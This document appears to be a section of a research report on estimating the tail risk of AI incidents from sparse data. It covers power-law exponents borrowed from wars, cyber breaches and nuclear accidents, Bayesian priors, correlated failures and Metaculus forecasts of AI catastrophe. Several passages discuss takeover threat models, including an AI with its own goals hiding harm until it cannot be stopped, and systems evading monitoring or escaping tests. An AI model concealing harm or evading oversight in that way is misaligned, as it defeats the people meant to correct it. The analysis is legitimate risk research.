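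A formal test would need many more incidents than any AI record contains to reliably detect a change in α. With 20 incidents before the change and 20 after it, a test at the 5% level would detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.7 only about a fifth of the time. The forecast would have been wrong by a factor of eight for years before the fall was statistically clear.

Among 11 language models of one type that people had rated, Wang found a strong rank correlation between model size and how fat the tail was at the top of the error-severity scale, with larger models having fatter tails. The correlation reversed when Wang lowered the threshold to include minor errors. One possible explanation is that larger models make fewer small mistakes but a higher share of their serious errors are outright fabrications. The result is suggestive, but it depends on the threshold and concerns test answers.

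A new capability could also add a different kind of incident without changing the existing ones. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) represents this with a mixture. Most losses come from a familiar distribution, such as one fitted to an older technology, and a small share ε come from a fat-tailed one:

P(loss ≥ s) = (1 − ε) × P_old(loss ≥ s) + ε × P_new(loss ≥ s)

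Suppose each incident in the invented record has a 2% chance of being a new kind with an α of 1.5, while the rest keep an α of 2.0. Incidents of at least $1 billion become 1.6 times as frequent, and those of at least $100 billion about seven times as frequent. But there is a 45% chance that none of the 40 incidents is of the new kind, in which case an analyst could fit the whole record well and still miss most of the risk from the largest incidents.

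The model's developers suggest that experts choose ε and the tail of the new distribution, then revise both as data arrive. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) instead lets the tail parameter vary with the characteristics of each company and event. An AI version could let α depend on how much money or equipment a system controls. That would be sensible with thousands of incidents, but with only 40, split into four equal groups, each group's estimate of α would have a standard error of about 0.3.

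Some changes in risk are too sudden for gradual revisions of an estimate to capture. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Trout and colleagues argue that a single release like this can alter the risk for everyone, even if the model works as intended. Losses from earlier years came from systems without that ability, so they are weak evidence of how large an incident involving it could be.

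### One model, many incidents

The standard error of 0.16 assumes 40 independent incidents. AI incidents may not be independent, because many companies rely on the same few models. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments. A faulty update from one of them could cause failures at thousands of companies on the same day.

Suppose the 40 incidents come from only ten faults, each of which caused four losses of similar size. The estimate of α stays at 2.0, but the analyst effectively has only ten observations. The standard error doubles to 0.32, and the 95% range for the return period widens to roughly 3 to 14,000 years. The usual formula would still give 24 to 1,700 years.

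Dependence can also cause a very large loss that a curve fitted to single companies would miss. If a bad update costs each of 1,000 companies $1 million, the total is $1 billion, although no company's loss exceeds the record's threshold. The exceedance rate of 0.005 a year does not include such losses.

Xu and colleagues show why insurers can't remove this risk by covering more customers. In a normal year, each customer has an independent loss with an average of A. With probability q, a shared failure occurs and the average becomes B. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches

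q(1 − q) × (B − A)²

which does not depend on the number of customers. If q is 1%, A is $10,000 and B is $1 million, the average loss is $19,900 per customer, but its standard deviation remains about $98,500 even with a million customers. For independent losses it would shrink towards zero.

Clustering changes the chance of a disaster as well as its size. The steady version of the invented record gives an expected 0.05 incidents of $1 billion per decade, or about a 5% chance of at least one. If such incidents always came in groups of five, the same expected number would mean only a 1% chance of any, but each occurrence would bring five incidents. Long quiet periods would be more common and therefore less reassuring.

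Companies that use AI can reduce this dependence. Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and that each provider runs several models with different weaknesses. These measures help when a model goes offline, but they help less when nobody notices the fault or when the same attack works on every provider's models.

Researchers can address the statistical problem by grouping incidents by cause instead of counting each victim separately. Henderson and colleagues combined more than 5,000 insurance claims into about 150 events this way, so a failure that hit hundreds of companies became one large event. A similar AI record would have fewer incidents and a fatter tail, but its standard errors would better reflect the real uncertainty. Researchers would need to know which model and version each company was using, and news reports often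 omit this.

### Bayesian estimates from few events

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst believes about the exponent α before seeing the data. The analyst then uses the data to update the prior, which gives a probability for each plausible value of α, and can average the rate of severe incidents over these values, weighted by their probabilities.

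For a power law with a known threshold, the calculation is short. Let S be the sum of ln(x/x_min) over the n incidents. A convenient prior for α − 1 is a gamma distribution, which works like m imaginary incidents whose logarithms add up to b. After the update, the count is m + n and the sum is b + S. The average probability that an incident reaches k times the threshold is then

P(X ≥ k × x_min) = ((b + S) / (b + S + ln k))^(m + n)

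A similar rule for the number of incidents per year pairs a gamma prior with the Poisson law. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) recommends that pairing for the frequency of costly events at AI software companies, with a generalised Pareto tail for catastrophes. In the invented record, uncertainty about the frequency matters much less than uncertainty about α, so the following figures use a fixed frequency.

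In the invented record, n and S are both 40. If m and b are close to zero, the prior has almost no weight, and the formula gives a probability of 0.0017 that an incident reaches $1 billion, compared with 0.001 from the single best estimate of α. As with the war estimates, averaging over α raises the rate, from one such incident per 200 years to one per 117 years. The chance of at least one in a decade rises from about 5% to 8%. The 95% range for the return period is about 28 to 2,000 years.

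To see how much the prior matters, suppose that one analyst expects an α of about 1.5, similar to that of wars, and another expects about 3. Each gives the prior as much weight as ten incidents. The table compares their average rates for the original record and for one with five incidents over the same eight years. The estimated α is 2.0 in both records.

| Prior for α | 40 incidents: one $1 billion loss every | 5 incidents: one $1 billion loss every |
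|---|---|---|
| Almost no weight | 117 years | 123 years |
| About 1.5, worth ten incidents | 46 years | 62 years |
| About 3, worth ten incidents | 252 years | 4,200 years |

The two analysts' answers differ by a factor of about five with 40 incidents and by a factor of 68 with only five. In the five-incident case, their answers mostly reflect what they believed at the start.

The two figures in the first row are similar for different reasons. Five incidents over eight years is a much lower frequency, and the best estimate of α alone would give a return period of 1,600 years. The Bayesian average is 123 years because five incidents can't rule out very fat tails. Values of α below 1.5 have only an 11% probability in this case, but they account for about 71% of the estimated rate. So even a prior with almost no weight can have a large effect, because it allows extremely fat tails that a few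 observations are unlikely to exclude.

An analyst also needs a prior for growth in exposure, and past incidents can do little to correct it. Suppose the analyst gives a 90% chance that exposure stays at last year's level and a 10% chance that it doubles every year for a decade. With α fixed at 2.0, the expected number of $1 billion incidents is 4.3, nearly all of it from the doubling case, but the chance of at least one is only 26%. A forecast should give both figures, because a reader who saw only the expected number would think such incidents were almost certain.

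An analyst can show how much an estimate depends on judgement by publishing the results for several priors. Where those results differ by a factor of 68, a single number would give a false impression of precision. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reserves its lowest tier of evidence for cases where no public data support even a rough estimate and experts can only suggest a range. It counts the lack of an order-of-magnitude estimate as a valid finding.

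*R-BED* treats losses similarly. It allows tail figures only where there is a defensible loss distribution, and otherwise has organisations describe a severe but plausible scenario and check whether they could withstand it. One such scenario is the failure of a component that many systems share. A company can prepare for that without knowing whether its return period is 60 years or 4,000, although an insurer still has to choose a number to set a price.

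## Borrowing a tail from wars, other disasters and forecasts

If the record of AI incidents is too short to estimate a tail exponent, an analyst can take one from a longer record of other events, such as wars or other disasters. The analyst then uses the AI record only to estimate the yearly rate of incidents above a threshold, and uses the borrowed exponent to estimate what share of them become very large.

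The formula for exceedance rates uses an event's size only as a ratio to the threshold, so an analyst can apply an exponent from battle deaths to losses in dollars. But the result is right only if the two kinds of event grow by the same mechanism, so that another tenfold increase is equally likely for both, or if similar things limit their size.

### Lookalike distributions

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Elija Perrier calls a borrowed curve a lookalike distribution and describes two ways to use one. The first is the mixture from the previous section, with its small share ε of fat-tailed losses. In the second, the analyst assumes that an AI system initially behaves exactly like whatever it replaced, refits the curve as data on the system arrive, and switches to a fatter-tailed curve if the fit is poor.

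Perrier's example is an imaginary supply chain that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Picking takes 10 units of time on average without AI and usually about 8 with it, but the AI system has a 2% chance of a delay drawn from a power law. In one simulation, using AI at all three stages cuts the chance that the total time exceeds 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from about 50 to 63.

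This pattern follows largely from the assumptions, since Perrier chose ε and the fat-tailed curves without data on real AI failures. In a second simulation, which used a different model of how failures spread, bad outcomes became more common as well as worse. Refitting would correct errors about ordinary failures fairly quickly, but a few dozen ordinary failures reveal little about extreme ones, so the method still needs a tail estimated from real data.

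### Data breaches and cyber losses

Cyber incidents are an obvious source for a tail because many AI losses will involve software failures or attacks. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) measured data breaches by the number of personal records lost and found a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1, or an α of about 1.7.

They explained this value by the sizes of organisations, which roughly follow Zipf's law, meaning that organisations at least ten times as large are ten times rarer. The largest possible breach grows as organisation size to the power 1.3, so a breach of V records requires an organisation of a size proportional to V^(1/1.3). The share of organisations that large falls as V^(−1/1.3), which gives a tail index of 1/1.3 ≈ 0.77, within the margin of error.

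If the size of the company using an AI system limits the loss, AI incidents could have a similar tail for the same reason. The argument fails when thousands of companies share a faulty model, because no single company's size limits the total loss.

The exponent for breaches has also changed over time. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records from January 2007 to April 2015. The number of large breaches per year barely changed, but the exponent α fell from 1.57 to 1.37. They also estimated that no breach could exceed about 200 million records, a limit they expected to grow by half within five years.

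That limit soon proved far too low. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) used US data up to September 2017, in which the largest hack had exposed 3 billion records, 15 times the estimated maximum. An analyst who had borrowed the limit for AI incidents would have ruled out events of a size that soon occurred among data breaches.

The later data also show that the tail became fatter only for hacks by outsiders. The α for these hacks fell from 1.6–1.7 before 2007 to 1.3–1.4 after 2015, while the sizes of accidental leaks and of breaches from lost or stolen devices stayed roughly stable. Anyone borrowing an exponent for AI must therefore decide whether AI incidents will resemble attacks or accidents. It is also uncertain which curve to use, because a log-normal fits the hacks since 2014 about as well as a power law with an upper limit.

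Converting records into money changes the exponent again. If cost grows as the number of records to the power b, the tail index for cost is the index for records divided by b. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate of b of 0.76, for moderate breaches, and another of 0.3, from data that include larger ones. For the same breaches, with a tail index of 0.35 for records, the first estimate gives an α for cost of 1.46 and an infinite mean loss, while the second gives an α of 2.17 and a finite mean loss.

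Estimates fitted directly to financial losses avoid this conversion. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies by Martin Eling and co-authors that put the tail index for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7, which corresponds to an α of 1.6 to 1.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) covers losses from 2008 to 2020 and finds that the mean is generally infinite across business sectors and types of risk. Henderson and colleagues derive their α of 1.74 from counts of victims. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data would cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

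Banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud, mistakes and failed systems, may be a closer match for AI errors in office work. In eight lines of banking business, the tail index ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, so α was between 1.7 and 2.2. Six of the eight indices were below 1, but only two were significantly below 1, so it is unclear whether the mean is infinite in most lines.

### Nuclear accidents

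Nuclear power resembles advanced AI in that engineers try to predict its worst failures before they happen. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares such predictions with recorded losses since 1957. Engineers predicted that losses above $1 billion would be extremely rare. The actual losses followed a power law with an α of 1.7 ± 0.1 and no visible upper limit, so a tail borrowed from the engineers' model would have been much too thin.

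Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and measured each by its total cost. They fitted curves to accidents costing at least $20 million. Before 1980, the costs had a thin, roughly exponential tail and a median of $283 million. Afterwards, the median fell to $77 million, but the tail became a power law with an α of about 1.55. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents.

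The change came soon after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which led to new training, simulators and emergency procedures. Wheatley and his co-authors suggest that these reforms suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. More complete reporting of small accidents could also have lowered the median. If the reforms do explain the change, better AI safeguards could likewise reduce the typical loss while leaving a fatter tail. An exponent estimated from data that predate the safeguards would then be wrong.

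### A count of historical catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population. Eleven events since 1500 have each killed at least 1% within a decade, a rate of about 0.02 per year.

For death rates above 1%, Steinhardt found that frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the death rate, which corresponds to an α of 2. Events that kill at least 10% of humanity would then occur about 0.002 times per year, or only about once since 1500, so the data constrain this part of the curve very weakly.

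The curve is flatter for smaller events. The rate falls only from 0.08 to 0.02 per year between death rates of 0.1% and 1%, which implies an α of about 1.6, close to the values for wars. Missing records could explain part of this flatness, because historians are more likely to have overlooked a small famine than a huge one. Steinhardt suspects that incomplete records also explain much of the apparent rise in catastrophes after 1850. He thinks the calm since the 1950s is real and attributes it to better food production and, more tentatively, to American power.

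The count gives no rate for AI catastrophes, since all the events that killed at least 1% were wars, famines or epidemics. Its relevance to AI depends on how those events grew. Steinhardt points out that pathogens spread by copying themselves and armies by coordinating, and that AI systems could do both. This is a reason to borrow a tail from epidemics and wars rather than from industrial accidents. But the α of 2 describes a mixture that includes famines, which grow in other ways, so it may not apply to wars or epidemics alone.

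### The same AI record with each exponent

The table applies these exponents to the invented AI record from the previous section, in which five incidents a year cost at least $1 million. It includes the exponents for wars and terrorist attacks for comparison.

| Source of the exponent | Data | Size measured by | α | A $1 billion AI incident every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks of US organisations | 2014–2017 | Records | 1.35 | 2 years |
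| Large data breaches | 2007–2015 | Records | 1.57, falling to 1.37 | 10 years, falling to 3 |
| Interstate wars | 1823–2003 | Battle deaths | 1.53 | 8 years |
| Nuclear accidents | 1980–2014 | Dollars | 1.55 | 9 years |
| Cyber losses | Published 2019–2020 | Money | 1.6–1.7 | 13–25 years |
| Armed conflicts | AD 1–2015 | All deaths | 1.67 | 20 years |
| Cyber events | 2020–2024 | Victims | 1.74 | 33 years |
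| Banks' operational losses | Published 2004 | Money | 1.7–2.2 | 25–800 years |
| Historical catastrophes | Since 1500 | Share of humanity killed | 2.0 | 200 years |
| Terrorist attacks | 1968–2007 | Deaths | 2.4 | 3,200 years |

The longest return period is about 1,400 times the shortest. Many of the exponents lie between 1.5 and 1.75, but that range may not be typical of disasters in general. The studies are not fully independent, since Didier Sornette co-authored at least four of them, and researchers tend to study risks that have already produced enormous losses.

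Even a short record can rule out some of these values. If the true α were 1.35, the 40 invented incidents would include 3.6 losses of at least $1 billion on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. An analyst should therefore use a borrowed exponent as a prior and update it with the AI data.

### A war exponent applied to human extinction

Analysts can also use a borrowed tail in reverse, to check whether an estimate for an extreme event is consistent with the chance of a smaller one. In one online exchange, a forecaster gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance that superintelligent AI, far more capable than people, would arrive within ten years. A critic multiplied the two and got a 6% chance of extinction within a decade.

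The critic then assumed that AI catastrophes have the same tail as wars and took 1.60 as its tail index. Extinction is ten times as large as the loss of 10% of the population, so the calculation was

0.1^1.60 ≈ 0.025, and 0.06 / 0.025 ≈ 2.39

This implies a 239% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity within ten years. The critic called that impossible and took it as evidence that 6% was much too high.

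But 1.60 is almost certainly the exponent of the density, α, rather than the tail index. It is the average of published estimates for battle deaths that range from 1.35 to 1.74, and Clauset's α of 1.53 is near the middle of that range. The summary that the critic relied on also compares these values with the usual range of 2 to 3 for power laws, a range that refers to α. The tail index is therefore 0.60, and the corrected calculation is

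0.1^0.60 ≈ 0.25, and 0.06 / 0.25 ≈ 0.24

A tenfold increase has a probability of about 25%, not 2.5%, and the implied chance of losing at least 10% of humanity is about 24%. The original figure was possible as an expected number of disasters, because an exceedance rate can be more than one. An expected 2.39 disasters would mean a 91% chance of at least one. With the corrected exponent, that chance is about 21%.

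The correction removes the absurdity, but the disagreement remains. The forecaster estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed only around 10% of humanity at about one in 1,000, so the total chance of one that killed 10% or more would be barely above 6%.

The conflict is greater for smaller disasters. Extending the corrected line down to 8,000 deaths, a millionth of the world's population, gives about 240 AI disasters in ten years, or 24 a year. The AI incident records contain nothing close to that many. A single war-like power law can therefore run from thousands of deaths to extinction only if the probability of extinction is far below 6%.

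### Whether AI catastrophes are all or nothing

The forecaster rejected the power law, arguing that a superintelligent system people could not control would kill either everyone or no one, so small incidents and extinction do not lie on the same curve. A war that kills 100 million people must first kill 10 million, but an AI system with goals of its own might avoid causing any visible harm until it could no longer be stopped.

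Nuclear accidents show that one technology can produce two separate groups of events. Wheatley and colleagues measured radiation releases on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. Releases between magnitudes 2 and 5 follow a power law, but the four above 5, at Kyshtym, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, are all between 7 and 8. The power law implies about one release that large among the 15 above magnitude 3.5. The researchers call such outliers dragon-kings and suggest that an accident becomes uncontrollable once enough systems have failed.

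The evidence for a separate group is modest, with a p-value of 0.04 from 15 releases. The gap is less clear in dollars, partly because Three Mile Island released a lot of radiation but caused relatively little damage. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) examines both measures and concludes that the largest accidents are outliers.

Even if they are, smaller accidents remain informative. An analyst can estimate how often serious releases occur and multiply that rate by the share that run away, here four out of 15. The same approach would work for AI if loss of control began with failures that researchers could count, such as systems that evade monitoring or escape from tests. The count would show how often failures occur, but nobody has data on the share that become catastrophes, because none has yet.

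The claim that the outcome must be all or nothing is harder to support. People might stop a hostile system after it had killed millions, or a less capable system might try to take control and fail. The forecaster also mentioned that a country could cause a partial catastrophe by giving an AI system control of its nuclear weapons. The reply holds only if all such cases together are much less likely than extinction.

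The effect of humans on other species offers a rough comparison. Steinhardt reports that about 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and that hunting by humans was probably the main cause outside islands. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites an average fall of 69% in wildlife populations since 1970. Humans therefore left many less capable species diminished but alive, which is some evidence against the all-or-nothing view. However, humans rarely set out to kill every member of a species, and an AI system that treated people as a threat might.

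The opposing view, that extreme AI events lie on the same curve as ordinary ones, has little direct support either. Freitas-Groff made a rare attempt to fit curves to deaths in the AI Incident Database and extend them to 8 billion deaths. The power laws gave a yearly chance of about 2 to 10 in 100,000 of an event that large, while normal and log-normal curves gave zero. None passed a goodness-of-fit test. The database contained a few dozen fatal incidents at most, and Freitas-Groff does not consider the exercise informative about extinction.

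Over ten years, the power-law figures come to between 0.02% and 0.1%, at least 60 times lower than the forecaster's 6%. But they rest on the assumption that future systems will fail in the same way as present ones, which the forecaster denies. The absence of medium-sized AI disasters so far doesn't show which view is right, because both are compatible with few or none.

Freitas-Groff also compared AI to newly dominant species, earlier inventions, product defects and known extinction threats. Across all the comparisons, the estimated chance that superhuman AI causes extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. The highest estimates depended on treating AI as similar to a new, more intelligent species. The choice of comparison matters here as much as the choice of exponent did for the invented record.

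### What forecasters say about disasters of different sizes

Forecasters can give a probability for each size of disaster without borrowing an exponent. The table gives estimates from early 2025 on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The last two rows come from multiplying the answers to separate questions: a 33% chance of any disaster that kills at least 10% of humanity, a 40% chance that AI is the cause, and a 50% chance that such an AI disaster kills at least 95%.

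| AI disaster | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | 2032 | 80% |
| Malfunction causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | 2032 | 25% |
| At least 10% of humanity killed | 2100 | 13% |
| At least 95% of humanity killed | 2100 | 7% |

Under the Poisson law, an 80% chance of at least one event means an expected 1.61 events, and a 25% chance means 0.29. The larger malfunctions are therefore about 5.6 times rarer. If forecasters were thinking mainly of deaths, which differ tenfold between the two questions, α is about 1.75. If they were thinking mainly of money, which differs 200-fold, α is about 1.32. The forecasts therefore fit both a tail like that of cyber events and one fatter than that of wars.

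Both the deaths-based exponent and the war exponent give much lower probabilities of extreme disasters than the forecasts do. If the rate is constant, a 25% chance of at least 1,000 deaths by 2032 implies about a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths by 2100 with the deaths-based α of 1.75, and about 0.2% with Clauset's α of 1.53 for wars. The forecast is 13%. The critic in the exchange about extinction found a similar gap when a power law fitted to Metaculus forecasts of smaller AI catastrophes gave a 0.004% chance of extinction before 2100.

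Growth in AI use could explain part of the gap, since the calculation assumes that disasters will be no more frequent in 2090 than in 2030. The questions also differ in scope, because the first two exclude disasters that people cause deliberately or through negligent supervision. A single power law with α of about 1.23 could fit the forecasts for both 1,000 and 800 million deaths, but it would put the chance of at least 100 deaths by 2032 at only about 39%, half the forecast. Taken at face value, the answers imply a curve that falls steeply among small disasters and then flattens, which would make sense if forecasters had a separate, runaway kind of catastrophe in mind.

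Prediction markets were less coherent. On Manifold, where users mostly bet play money, prices implied a 56% chance that AI would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but only a 55% chance that it would kill at least 1,000. The first chance cannot be higher, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had traded on either question. Two nearly identical questions about whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 had prices of 13% and 5%. Prices for extinction are especially unreliable, because nobody could collect on a correct bet that it would happen.

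The Metaculus forecasters also disagreed about how often an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. Their median answer was that half of the AI disasters that kill at least 10% of humanity would kill at least 95%, which corresponds to an α of about 1.31. Clauset's exponent for wars would make the share 30%. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 87.5%, which corresponds to an α from 1.84 down to 1.06. Forecasters near the top of that range expect almost any AI disaster on this scale to kill nearly everyone, while those near the bottom expect most of humanity to survive in most cases. The median may therefore reflect a split between two groups more than a shared belief about the tail's shape.
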